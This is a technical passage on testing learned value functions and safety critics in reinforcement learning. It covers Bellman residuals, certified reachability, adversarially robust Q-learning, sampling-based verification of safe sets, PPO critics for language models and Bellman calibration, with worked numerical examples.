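A third approach gives the whole question to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula or proves that there are none. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to continuous-time systems. Let g(x) be zero or negative exactly when state x is unsafe. The value V(t, x) is the lowest g that the system, starting from state x at time t, will reach by the end time T if the controller acts to keep g high and a disturbance acts to lower it. A state is in danger if its value is zero or less.

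The true value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a continuous-time counterpart of the Bellman equation:

∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0, with V(T, x) = g(x) at the end.

H is the rate at which V changes as the state moves, under the best control and the worst disturbance. The residual is the absolute value of the left-hand side. The program can calculate it at any point from the network's derivatives and the known dynamics, without sampling a next state.

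Suppose that the residual is below ε₂ at every time and state, and that the network's error at the end time is below ε₁. Solanki and colleagues show that

value error at time t ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ · (T − t).

Without discounting, the limit on the error grows by ε₂ for each unit of remaining time. With ε₁ = 0.015 and ε₂ = 0.285, for example, the limit is 0.015 at the end, about 0.16 half a unit earlier and 0.3 one unit earlier. A state is certainly safe if its learned value is above the limit, and certainly in danger if its value is below minus the limit. The certificate doesn't determine whether states in between are safe.

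To certify ε₁ and ε₂, the researchers turn the network and the dynamics into a formula and use the solver dReal to search for a point that violates either limit. dReal allows small numerical deviations, so a violation may be spurious, but if it finds that no violation exists, the limits hold at every point in the region. After a violation, the researchers continue training and take 10% of the samples from near that point. Their training loss includes the largest residual in each batch as well as the mean, because the certificate depends on the worst point.

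In their published example, a point moves along a line and the controller sets its acceleration, so the state consists of position and velocity. V describes which states the point can reach from a set of starting states within one unit of time. The network has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. The researchers lowered the limit on the value error by 10% after each success.

| Limit on the value error | Training time | Solver time | Result |
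|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 837 s | 1,367 s | Certified |
| 0.27 | none | 22 s | Violation found |
| 0.27 | 181 s | 2,735 s | Certified |
| 0.243 | none | 5,537 s | Certified |
| 0.2187 | none | 237 s | Violation found |

Further training could not reach the last limit, so 0.243 is the best certified result. The listed steps took about three hours, 91% of it spent in the solver. The solver found violations in minutes, but a proof took 23 to 92 minutes. A limit of 0.243 is fairly wide for this problem, where g is −0.5 at the centre of the starting set.

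Solanki and colleagues note that dReal limits network size in practice, because each extra neuron makes the formula more complex. Their software includes other examples, such as a pursuit game, but the paper reports computing times only for the two-variable system. Methods that accept a small, stated probability of error do not need a complete proof. A certificate applies only to the dynamics in the formula, so it may not hold for a robot with worn joints. The region has to contain every state the system can pass through before the end time, since residuals outside it could affect the values inside.

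### Vulnerable states near almost every state

The largest residual also matters when an attacker can tamper with the agent's observations. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who shifts the observed state by a small distance without changing the real state. Their Bellman infinity-error is the true maximum of the absolute residual in the Bellman optimality equation.

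They construct a task in which a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small average value error and choose the right action in almost every state, yet nearly every state has a neighbour within the attacker's reach where the function chooses the wrong action. This is possible because narrow spikes in the error add little to its average. Suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.01. If the value of a wrong action spikes every 0.02, every state is within the attacker's reach of a spike. If each of the 50 spikes is 0.0000001 wide and at most 1 high, the mean value error for that action is at most 0.000005, and there is a 95% chance that none of 10,000 random test states falls in a spike.

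If the largest value error is small enough, such spikes can't occur, and the only vulnerable states in the constructed task are those near the point where the best action changes. Li and colleagues also prove that a small largest residual implies a small largest value error, but a small average residual doesn't always.

These results show that such functions are possible, but ordinary training may not produce them. A spike of height 1 and width 0.0000001 has a slope of about 20 million, so a network with a moderate Lipschitz constant can't represent one.

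The training method CAR-DQN changes the DQN loss in two ways. For each recorded transition, it searches for the nearby observation whose Q-value is farthest from the target. It then weights each transition in proportion to e^(error/λ), so larger errors count more. With λ = 1 and errors of 1, 1 and 3, the third transition gets 79% of the weight. As λ approaches zero, only the largest error in the batch counts, and with a very large λ all transitions count equally.

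The loss is only a substitute for the true maximum. The log has no next state for an altered observation, so the method uses the original observation's backup. The version that uses interval propagation has only 32 transitions in each batch. The underlying objective also weights each residual by how often the policy visits the state and action, so a large residual in a rare, dangerous state may have little effect.

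The researchers trained agents on four Atari games and attacked them with PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The table gives the average scores on RoadRunner, the hardest of the four.

| Training loss | Score without attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 43,795 | 0 |
| Root mean square error | 30,620 | 0 |
| Worst nearby observation, all transitions equal | 40,890 | 36,760 |
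| Worst nearby observation, larger errors weighted more (λ = 1) | 49,500 | 48,230 |
| Worst nearby observation, only the largest error in the batch | 25,160 | 24,540 |

Li and colleagues interpret the comparison between the first two losses and the fourth as evidence that the maximum is necessary. The other two rows suggest that most of the protection comes from the search for the worst nearby observation, since an equal average over the batch already raises the score under attack from 0 to 36,760. Using only the largest error in the batch gave a lower score than the equal average. The paper doesn't report the true maximum residual of any agent, so the scores don't show whether training reduced it.

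The experiments also show a large gap between searching for the worst case and proving a bound on it. One version of CAR-DQN uses PGD to search for the worst nearby observation during training, and the other uses interval propagation to get an upper limit on the error. The PGD version scored 43,286 on RoadRunner under attack, but the share of frames in which interval-type bounds proved that no permitted change could alter its action was 0%. The bounds were too loose to rule out a successful attack, which doesn't mean that one would succeed in every frame.

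*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy directly, and tests the Atari agents against stronger attacks. The next table compares the interval version of CAR-DQN with RADIAL-DQN, an earlier method whose loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty based on interval bounds.

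| Game and largest pixel change | CAR-DQN | RADIAL-DQN |
|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner, 1/255 | 49,456 | 45,990 |
| RoadRunner, 3/255 | 28,588 | 42,162 |
| RoadRunner, 5/255 | 15,592 | 23,248 |
| BankHeist, 1/255 | 1,348 | 1,342 |
| BankHeist, 3/255 | 1,332 | 1,346 |
| BankHeist, 5/255 | 1,191 | 1,093 |

CAR-DQN trained with changes of up to 1/255, and on RoadRunner its advantage did not extend to larger ones.

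## Testing rare and safety-relevant states

Proving a limit for every state is impractical for most large networks, so an evaluator usually has to look for dangerous errors by sampling. Suppose that in the log of 10,000 transitions, the ten with a residual of 20 are steps on which a robot drives off a ledge. Each fall ends the episode with a penalty of 20, which the Q-function does not predict.

### How a missed penalty spreads to earlier states

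The Q-value of the last step is 20 too high. The backup for the previous step uses this inflated value, so that step's Q-value can be almost 20 too high and still satisfy the Bellman equation. In a deterministic environment, the missed penalty adds γᵏ × 20 to the value error k steps before the fall.

| Steps before the fall, γ = 0.99 | Absolute residual | Value error from the missed penalty |
|---|---|---|
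| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 18.1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 12.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 7.3 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The small residuals on the way can change the error at 50 steps by at most 0.4.

Suppose the robot reaches a junction 50 steps before the ledge. The learned value is 10 for the short route, which leads over the ledge, and 5 for a detour. The correct value of the short route is about −2, so the robot should take the detour, but it takes the short route. An evaluator who inspects residuals only at the junction, where the robot makes the decision, finds a residual of 0.01 and no sign of the error.

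Ten bad residuals can therefore distort a large part of the value function. The missed penalty adds more than 1 to the value error at each of the last 299 steps before a fall, which is almost 3,000 of the 10,000 transitions if all ten episodes were at least that long.

If the log had contained no fall, the satisfied fraction would have been 100%, and the mean residual and the sampled maximum would both have been 0.01. The value at the junction would still have been 12 too high. Such a log is likely if a careful operator collected it and always turned back before the ledge.

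In a random environment, the value error also depends on how likely the fall is. If the last step has only a 1% chance of leading over the ledge, its residual is 0.2, and the missed penalty adds 0.12 to the value error at the junction. An error of 0.12 may be acceptable in a forecast of the average return, but someone who has to keep falls below one in 10,000 runs needs an estimate of the failure probability itself.

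### Testing each group of states separately

The evaluator should define the dangerous states before the test, using quantities that don't depend on the value function, such as the distance to the ledge or the robot's speed. A definition based on the learned values would miss the states near the ledge, because the Q-function assigns them high values. If the evaluator draws the boundaries after seeing the residuals, a group can include so many other states that its failures are hard to see.

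Ordinary runs may contain few dangerous states, so the test should start some episodes near them. In *λ-Reachability*, a study of safety estimates for humanoid robots, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) began each simulated episode with a random event that drove the robot towards danger. They pushed the real robot and threw balls at it. The evaluator also has to check that the system could reach the starting states in actual use.

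Choosing the starting states doesn't change the residual at any state, but making a rare disturbance more frequent does. Suppose an action has a 0.001 probability of exposing the robot to a gust that blows it off the ledge, and the Q-function is correct except that it misses the resulting penalty of 20. The residual is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. If the simulator raises the gust's probability to 0.1, the average TD error becomes 2. To correct this, the evaluator weights each draw by its real probability divided by its simulated one, which is 0.01 for draws with a gust and 1.11 for the others. The average is then 0.02 again, but 1,000 draws contain about 100 gusts instead of one.

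The report should give the count, mean signed residual, high quantile and maximum for each group. For the original log, it might look like this, assuming the small residuals are positive and negative equally often.

| Group | Transitions | Mean signed residual | 99th percentile of absolute residuals | Largest absolute residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 m from the ledge | 9,500 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
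| Within 1 m, no fall | 490 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fall | 10 | +20 | Too few transitions | 20 |

Ten transitions are too few to estimate a 99th percentile, because the largest of ten independent residuals has only a 10% chance of reaching it. With 299, the chance is 95%. Even if all ten transitions had satisfied the tolerance, up to 26% of such transitions could still violate it, at 95% confidence. It is therefore worth starting episodes near the ledge until the group has at least 300 independent transitions.

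The evaluator should then run the policy forward from each decision point and add up the discounted signed residuals. From the junction, the 50 steps before the fall contribute between −0.4 and +0.4, and the fall contributes 12.1. At γ = 0.99, a missed penalty of 20 adds more than 1 to the error if the penalty is up to 298 steps away, so each run should last about 300 steps. The detour needs the same check, because the choice also depends on the detour's value. A recorded path can replace the run only if the evaluated policy produced it, since the careful operator's path turns back before the ledge. In a random environment, the evaluator needs many runs from each junction, because the fall may occur in only a few of them.

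### Why optimistic and pessimistic errors differ in cost

Suppose the ledge doesn't exist, but the Q-function contains a false penalty of 20 there. The short route is then worth 10, but its learned value is about −2, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 5, and loses 5. When the ledge is real and the Q-function misses the penalty, the robot takes the short route and gets about −2 instead of 5, a loss of about 7. The residual is +20 for the missed penalty and −20 for the false one, so the satisfied fraction, the mean absolute residual and the sampled maximum are the same in both cases.

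The two losses are similar only if a penalty of 20 reflects the full harm of a fall. If a fall destroys the robot or injures someone, missing the penalty is much worse than making an unnecessary detour. An evaluator can therefore set a tighter tolerance near a hazard for optimistic errors than for pessimistic ones.

The errors also differ in how easy they are to find. Trial runs tend to expose an inflated value because the policy moves toward it, although it may take an accident to reveal the error. If the value is too low, the policy stays away, so its own trajectories never contain the residual of −20. To find this error, the evaluator has to start episodes on the short route or force the robot to take it.

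### Critics that estimate the probability of failure

A safety critic separates the estimate of danger from the estimate of reward. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train one in an environment where failures do little harm. When the robot later learns a new task, the critic blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. Its Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

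where i(s) again marks failure states. Without discounting, this would be the probability that the policy eventually fails. Srinivasan and colleagues add the discount factor to limit how far back the failure signal spreads.

With discounting, the critic no longer estimates a plain probability of failure. At γ = 0.99, certain failure 50 steps ahead has a value of 0.61, the same as a 61% chance of failure on the next step. If the limit is 0.1, even the exact solution permits an action that leads to certain failure 230 steps later. At γ = 0.9, it permits one that leads to certain failure 22 steps later. An evaluator should therefore convert the limit into a number of steps and compare this with the time the system needs to avoid the hazard.

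The critic's estimates also depend on how the robot behaves after the action. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that training data from many policies can make the critic too pessimistic. If a random early policy often fell after a careful step, the critic may label the careful step dangerous. So they train the critic on runs in which it already blocks risky actions. A test therefore has to take the next action a′ from this constrained policy.

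Other critics are pessimistic on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, add a term to the training loss that raises the estimated failure probability for actions the current policy prefers and lowers it for recorded actions. If the critic could set each value independently, training would settle at

residual = α × (policy's probability of the action / its share of the data − 1),

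where α is the strength of the extra term. Suppose that α is 0.001 and that the policy chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, while their shares of the data are 40% and 60%. The residuals are +0.001 and −0.00067, which average +0.00067 under the policy. If this holds at every step, the critic overstates the failure probability by about 0.067 at γ = 0.99. A state with a correct value of 0.05 then gets about 0.117 and falls on the unsafe side of a limit of 0.1.

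A test with a very small tolerance would reject this critic for violating the Bellman equation, even though the violation is deliberate. A more useful test checks that the average signed residual under the policy is nowhere negative, because overestimating a failure probability is the cautious error.

During training, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' agent accepts an action only if its estimated risk is below (1 − γ) times the gap between the permitted and the recent failure rate. With a permitted rate of 10%, a recent rate of 4% and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.0006. The agent draws up to 100 actions and takes the least risky one if none passes. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, the method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than earlier methods. This is evidence that the caution worked, but it doesn't show that the estimated probabilities were accurate.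 The environment supplies only a failure signal, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything.

### A critic for the worst moment

A safety critic can also estimate how close the system will come to failure. Let g(s) be a safety margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, which is negative in failure states. The value of a state is the lowest margin on the path ahead, so the worst moment replaces the sum of rewards:

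V(s) = min( g(s), V(s′) ).

A robot that passes an obstacle at 0.2 m and then spends an hour in open space has a value of 0.2 before it passes. If the value were a sum of margins, the hour in open space would outweigh the near miss.

The undiscounted equation is difficult to train with because standard convergence proofs require contraction, meaning that each backup brings any two candidate functions closer together. The undiscounted backup can leave the largest difference between them unchanged. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced the discounted equation that *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* also uses. The discounted backup is γ times the undiscounted backup plus (1 − γ) times the current margin. *λ-Reachability* interprets γ as the probability that the episode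 continues. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that temporal-difference learning can converge to the discounted equation's solution.

The exact solution can label a state safe even when failure is unavoidable, as in the earlier example of a failure 69 steps ahead. Suppose a car 5 m from a wall can no longer stop and gets 0.1 m closer with each step. It hits the wall after 50 steps, and the margin then stays at −1. The exact discounted value is +0.48 at γ = 0.99 and −0.83 at γ = 0.999, so only the higher discount factor correctly labels the state unsafe.

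But raising γ makes the residual test weaker. As with ordinary rewards, the largest value error can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) times the largest residual. If no residual exceeds 0.001, the learned values are within 0.1 of the exact discounted values at γ = 0.99, but only within 10 at γ = 0.9999. An evaluator who raises γ to put the boundary in the right place may therefore need another way to check the values.

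*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) instead multiplies the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ and then takes the minimum. In the car example, the value is −0.99⁵⁰ = −0.61, so the sign is correct even at γ = 0.99. This keeps the boundary in place, but the values of distant failures become very small. A crash 500 steps ahead has a value of −0.007, so an error of 0.01 is enough to reverse the label.

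Discounting can have the opposite effect when the system has to reach a goal as well as avoid failure. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, show that it then gives a conservative approximation of the set of states from which the system can succeed. The approximation excludes some of these states but can be made as close to the true set as desired. An evaluator therefore has to know which equation the critic solves before deciding whether discounting makes its estimate conservative.

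These results concern exact solutions, but Chen and colleagues tested learned critics on a simulated humanoid and a real one that had to avoid collisions. They compared training on the discounted one-step equation with their own method, which takes the worst margin over up to 200 recorded steps before it uses a learned value. They also trained a third network directly on the worst margin in the rest of each trajectory. The table gives the mean squared value error and then, of the states from which the robot violated the safety limit, the share labelled safe.

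| Training method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted one-step equation | 0.18, 60% | 0.75, 72% |
| Several steps at a time | 0.13, 6% | 0.48, 31% |
| Worst margin of the whole trajectory | 0.14, 2% | 0.48, 23% |

In simulation, the one-step critic's mean squared error was only 0.04 higher than that of the third network, but it missed 60% of the unsafe states instead of 2%. The average error hid most of this difference, so a test of a safety critic should report the error rate among unsafe states separately. (The true labels are themselves estimates, because the researchers assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of an episode would remain safe.)

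Chen and colleagues blame the one-step backups, which move information about a failure back by only one step per update. Their experiment doesn't fully separate this from the effect of discounting. A version of their own method with one-step targets, which they describe as undiscounted, missed almost as many unsafe states. But by default the method uses the learned next value with probability 0.99 and otherwise ignores it, so the average target for a single step is exactly that of the discounted equation at γ = 0.99.

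### Correcting a learned safe set by simulation

An evaluator with a simulator can test the safe set directly. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) starts from a learned value function whose positive values should mark safe states. The function also defines a controller that always steers towards higher values. If the controller fails from a state with a positive value, the "safe" label was wrong for that controller.

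Their method finds a margin δ and treats a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds δ:

1. Draw N random states from the region and simulate the controller from each one until the end time.
2. Set δ to the highest learned value among the states from which the controller failed.
3. Draw N new states with values above δ and simulate again. If the controller fails from any of them, raise δ to the highest value among these failures.
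4. Repeat until a batch contains no failure.

For example, if the controller fails from states with values of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, δ becomes 0.3. The next batch contains only states with values above 0.3.

The number of samples depends on the permitted share of unsafe states, ε, and on β, the permitted probability that the guarantee is wrong:

N ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

Lin and Bansal choose ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, which gives N = 75,683 samples. If a batch of this size contains no failure, at most 0.1% of the remaining set is unsafe, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. The formula gives more samples than necessary. For a single batch without failures, the exact binomial calculation gives about 36,800 at the same confidence and about 3,000 at 95%.

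The researchers first tested the method on a simulated car that has to avoid a circle, using a deliberately undertrained network. The method stopped after four rounds with δ = 0.37. With a fully trained network, δ was −0.0016, so the learned set was slightly too cautious. For three cars that must avoid each other, a problem with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. The researchers then drew a million new states from each corrected set, including one for a rocket landing, and found between 3 and 32 failures per million, well below the permitted 1,000.

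In the undertrained network, the unsafe states labelled safe were concentrated around one heading of the car, but the single margin also removed many safe states at other headings. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the controller would fail, used its predictions to divide the states into ten groups, and found a separate margin for each group. This discarded fewer safe states, so the verified safe set grew by 35%. Testing by group also showed where the errors were, as it does with residuals.

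### Accepting some failures in the sample

The original method can't verify a set if even one sampled state fails. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, allow k failures among N samples. They find the highest share of unsafe states compatible with this count, using the same binomial calculation as for violations of a tolerance. In one test on the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 samples failed, so at least 99.979% of the set is safe, with 90% confidence.

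The same result follows from conformal prediction, a method that uses errors on calibration samples to bound the error on new samples from the same source. An evaluator can therefore use either derivation and report the same figure.

Allowing failures makes the verified set larger but the guarantee weaker. In the three-car problem, lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the verified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. Lin and Bansal call the reduction in safety small, but the permitted share of unsafe states is 26 times as high. Because β is very small, an evaluator can compare 1,000 possible margins on one sample, and the probability that any of the stated limits is wrong is still at most 10⁻¹³.

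Retraining the value function on the results of simulated runs can enlarge the verified safe set without weakening the guarantee. The retraining loss weighted cautious errors a thousandth as much as optimistic ones. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, the original function had no verifiable safe set at the 99.99% level, while the retrained function had one with a volume of 0.19.

### An application to larger systems

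In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) apply this verification to systems with up to 40 state variables. They compare training on equation residuals alone with training that also uses approximate values from simulation. For each sampled state, a program tries 100 control sequences in each of ten rounds and keeps the one whose smallest margin is largest. In a final stage, the loss gives extra weight to unsafe states that the network labels safe.

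The table shows how much could be verified with each value function at ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. The first three rows give shares of the state space, and the last row gives shares of the true set.

| System | Residuals alone | With simulated values |
|---|---|---|
| Drone between floor and ceiling | 0% | 24.6% |
| Quadrotor near a pillar, 13 variables | 71.3% | 93.7% |
| Model racing car on a track, 7 variables | 0% | 76.1% |
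| Mathematical test system, 40 variables | 38.2% | 97.1% |

For the drone, the researchers could also compute the true safe set, which covers 26.2% of the state space. Training on residuals alone gave a mean squared value error of 7.81, compared with 0.009 for training with the simulated values. Feng and colleagues warn that learned values can be far from the truth even when the residual loss looks low. On the race track, the network trained on residuals alone learned only the car's current distance from the edge, which is a poor guide to whether a car at high speed can stay on the track.

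Training on simulated values without the residual loss was not enough either. For the drone, a network trained this way on about 10 million values had a mean squared error of 0.41, but its outputs were too noisy to give a verifiable safe set. The residual was therefore useful in training, but simulated runs were necessary to check whether the safe set was correct.

### What a guarantee of 99.9% covers

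The guarantee is an average over the set the evaluator sampled from. At ε = 0.001, one state in a thousand may still be unsafe, and the unsafe states may all be close together. Such a region can be wide when there are many variables. In a 13-dimensional state space, a box covering 59% of the range of every variable has only 0.1% of the volume.

The system may also visit states in different proportions from those in the sample. Lin and Bansal draw states uniformly, but a quadrotor on an inspection flight might spend half its time close to the pillar. If a region makes up 0.1% of the volume but half of the starting states in use, the controller could fail in half of all runs without violating the guarantee. An evaluator who knows the distribution of starting states in use should sample from it instead.

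The result also applies only to the simulated controller, time span and dynamics. For the quadrotor and the racing car, each simulated run covers one second. Feng and colleagues separately used the value function to correct an unsafe driving controller for up to 25 seconds. The original controller crashed in all 30 test runs, and the corrected one in none. Zero crashes in 30 independent runs is still compatible with a crash rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence.

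Neither Lin and Bansal nor Feng and colleagues cover worst-case disturbances, such as a gust that always blows towards the obstacle. The humanoid results show how much a critic's accuracy can change outside the simulator. The multi-step method missed 6% of the unsafe states in simulation and 31% on the real robot.

Testing groups of states separately can reduce the problem of averages. Suppose that 2% of a verified safe set lies within a metre of an obstacle. An overall limit of 0.1% on the unsafe fraction would still allow 5% of those states to be unsafe. An evaluator can run the same procedure on those states alone, and 75,683 samples of them would lower the group's limit to 0.1%.

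## Checking values against returns and reporting the result

Evaluators can use simulation to correct learned values as well as safety margins. If they can run the policy, they can compare each predicted value with the rewards that follow.

### Comparing predictions with returns

The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards. The evaluator runs the policy for many episodes from a test state and action, then compares the average return with the learned value. No learned value enters this average, so an offset shared by all the learned values can't cancel as it does in the residual.

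Two errors affect the comparison. If the evaluator cuts each episode after H steps, the average omits

γᴴ × expected value at step H.

The other is the sampling error, which is the standard deviation of the returns divided by the square root of the number of episodes.

Suppose that γ is 0.99, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the function predicts 60 for a start state. The evaluator runs 400 episodes of 500 steps, and their returns have a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of 8. The value at the cutoff can't exceed 100, so the omitted part of the return is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰ × 100 = 0.66. The standard error is 8/√400 = 0.4, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.8. The true value therefore lies between about 51.2 and 53.4, and the prediction is 6.6 to 8.8 too high.

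Halving the omitted part takes only 69 more steps per episode, whereas halving the sampling error takes four times as many episodes. The evaluator could also add the learned value at the cutoff, which leaves an error of γᴴ times the value error at that point, but the comparison then depends partly on the function being tested.

Errors of opposite sign can cancel when the differences between predicted values and returns are averaged across many start states. Squaring the differences first prevents this but adds the variance of the returns. If the returns have a standard deviation of 8, even a perfect value function has a mean squared difference of 64 with one episode per state. Averaging the returns from 100 episodes per state before squaring reduces this to 0.64.

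If the function estimates the best achievable return, the evaluator can run the greedy policy. That policy's expected return can't exceed the best policy's, so an average return clearly above the prediction shows that the prediction is too low. If the average return is below the prediction, the prediction may be too high or the greedy policy may be poor, but in both cases the function predicts the greedy policy's return badly.

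### Critics in language-model training

This comparison is unusually easy with language models. When PPO trains a model to solve mathematical problems, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The only reward usually comes at the end, and it is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. With these rewards, the correct value of a partial answer is the probability that the model will go on to finish it correctly. A researcher can estimate this probability by having the model complete the same partial answer many times and calculating the fraction that are correct.

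Residuals are a poor test of the critic, the network that learns these values. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time with answers of 1,000 tokens, and the critic gives 0.4 to every partial answer. Its TD error is zero at the first 999 steps and either +0.4 or −0.6 at the last, so at least 99.9% of the steps are within any tolerance. The mean squared TD error is 0.24/1,000. A perfect critic would have the same mean squared TD error, because its TD errors are uncorrelated and their expected squares also add up to 0.24, the variance of the final reward. Neither the satisfied fraction nor the mean shows that the constant critic gives promising and hopeless partial answers the same value.

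Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, found that trained critics come close to this constant. They sampled about 5,000 partial answers to 1,000 mathematical problems and estimated the value of each from 20 continuations. They kept the 1.5-billion-parameter language model fixed while they trained the critic, so a changing policy can't explain the result. The simplest alternative to a critic is the average reward of 40 answers to the same prompt, which ignores the partial answer. Its mean absolute error was 0.164, while the better of two PPO critics had an error of 0.161 on unseen data and 0.152 on its training data. On science questions, the average had an error of 0.215, and the critic had 0.220 on unseen data and 0.198 on its training data.

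The references are uncertain. If the true success rate is 0.5, an estimate from 20 continuations misses it by 0.09 on average, so even a perfect critic would show some error. Chen and colleagues still got a better estimate by grouping answers that had reached the same intermediate numbers and averaging their rewards, which lowered the error on the mathematical problems to 0.136. On the science questions, where such numbers are rare, this method did no better than the plain average.

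*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls the problem value flattening and reports it in language models and in a small controlled task, where it worsened as the number of states grew. The paper attributes it to the critic's loss, which favours similar values within one answer. This is plausible because every position in an answer leads to the same final reward, so the critic's target is the same throughout.

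*Privy to the Foil* (2026) uses 256 continuations per partial answer to reduce the uncertainty of the references. The PPO critic's error generally increased as the answers got longer. At the last position tested, its mean squared error was about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the paper's own critic. (Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25.) The PPO critic correctly identified the better of two partial answers 78% of the time, compared with 94% for the paper's critic.

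The change in value along an answer also matters, because PPO uses it to decide which parts of the answer to reinforce. *TPPO* (2026) therefore compares the change in the critic's value between two positions with the change in the success rate of continuations. Suppose the success rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over a passage while the critic's value rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If the answer is correct, the advantages (final reward minus value) are 0.50 and 0.45 using the critic's values but 0.4 and 0.7 using the success rates, so the critic reverses their order. This check can't detect a constant error in the critic's values, so it complements a comparison of the values themselves.

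*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related failure, with two examples in which the critic's value did not fall at the step where a reasoning error occurred. These examples are weak evidence that the value was wrong, because a model that usually notices and corrects its mistakes may have almost the same chance of success after the error. Comparing the success rates of continuations from just before and just after the error would show whether the value should have fallen.

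Better values may also improve training. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a critic that ranked states more accurately led to a better policy than a standard pretrained critic did. The policy trained with the standard critic ended only slightly ahead of methods without a critic.

### Bellman calibration

When nobody can run the policy, the evaluator needs a check that works on recorded transitions. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose one that is weaker than the Bellman equation but easier to estimate. A value function V is Bellman calibrated if

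V(s) = average of r + γ · V(s′) over all states with the same learned value as s,

with actions chosen by the policy under evaluation. If the function gives 50 to a thousand different states, their backups must average 50, but individual backups may differ.

The calibration error is the root mean square of the groups' average residuals, with each group weighted by its number of states. It can detect a constant offset. For example, at γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high in every state has an average residual of 1 in every group, so its calibration error is 1.

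van der Laan and Kallus relate this figure to the value error:

root mean square value error ≤ √C / (1 − γ) × (calibration error + refinement error).

The refinement error is the smallest root mean square value error achievable by relabelling the learned values, for example by replacing every 50 with 40. C equals 1 if the states follow a stationary distribution and grows if the policy moves towards states that are rare in the data. The paper calls the result a decomposition, but it is an upper bound, so the two terms don't add up to the actual value error.

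The function with the offset of 100 has a refinement error of zero, because subtracting 100 from each value corrects it. The limit is then 1/(1 − 0.99) × 1 = 100, which equals the value error.

A second example shows that a perfectly calibrated function can be wrong in every state. Suppose a robot stays forever in one of two equally common rooms. Each step earns 0 in the first room and 0.1 in the second, so at γ = 0.99 the true values are 0 and 10. A function that gives 5 to every state has a residual of +0.05 in the first room and −0.05 in the second. All states belong to one group, so the residuals average zero and the function is perfectly calibrated, but every value is wrong by 5. The refinement error is also 5, because relabelling can't separate the rooms, and the limit is 500.

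Grouping states of equal learned value can also hide errors in dangerous states. In the earlier ledge example, the overrated states just before a fall share groups with states that really are good. If the ten falls belong to a group of 2,000 transitions, they raise its average residual by only 0.1, so the evaluator still has to test dangerous states separately.

### Estimating the calibration error

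Averaging over a group reduces the noise of random next states without a simulator. If single TD errors have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 500 transitions has noise of about 0.045. Squaring the averages would still add some of this noise to the result. van der Laan and Kallus avoid this by estimating each group's average without the transition in question:

squared calibration error ≈ average of (targetᵢ − Vᵢ) × (average target of other transitions with similar values − Vᵢ).

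As with two independent draws from a simulator, the noise in the two factors is independent and averages zero.

If another policy collected the data, the target needs a correction. The evaluator trains a second model to predict the backup for each state and action, and sets

target = average predicted backup over the policy's actions + w × (sampled backup − predicted backup of the recorded action),

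where w is the policy's probability of the recorded action divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The average target is right if either the weights or the predictions are right. If the two policies rarely choose the same actions, a few large weights can dominate the result. The paper then recommends calibrating a Q-function on the logged state–action pairs, which needs no weights because the policy enters only through the next action. The result applies only to the pairs in the log.

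The researchers also repaired miscalibrated functions by fitting a curve that converts each old value into a new one, without changing the network. In simulations with known values, they could check how closely the calibration error followed the value error. The table shows results for one type of curve, which preserves the order of the values.

| Fault in the original values | Mean squared value error after repair, relative to before | Calibration error after repair, relative to before |
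|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale and offset | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Training stopped after four updates | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Rewards changed after training | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Non-linear distortion | 0.92 | 0.54 |

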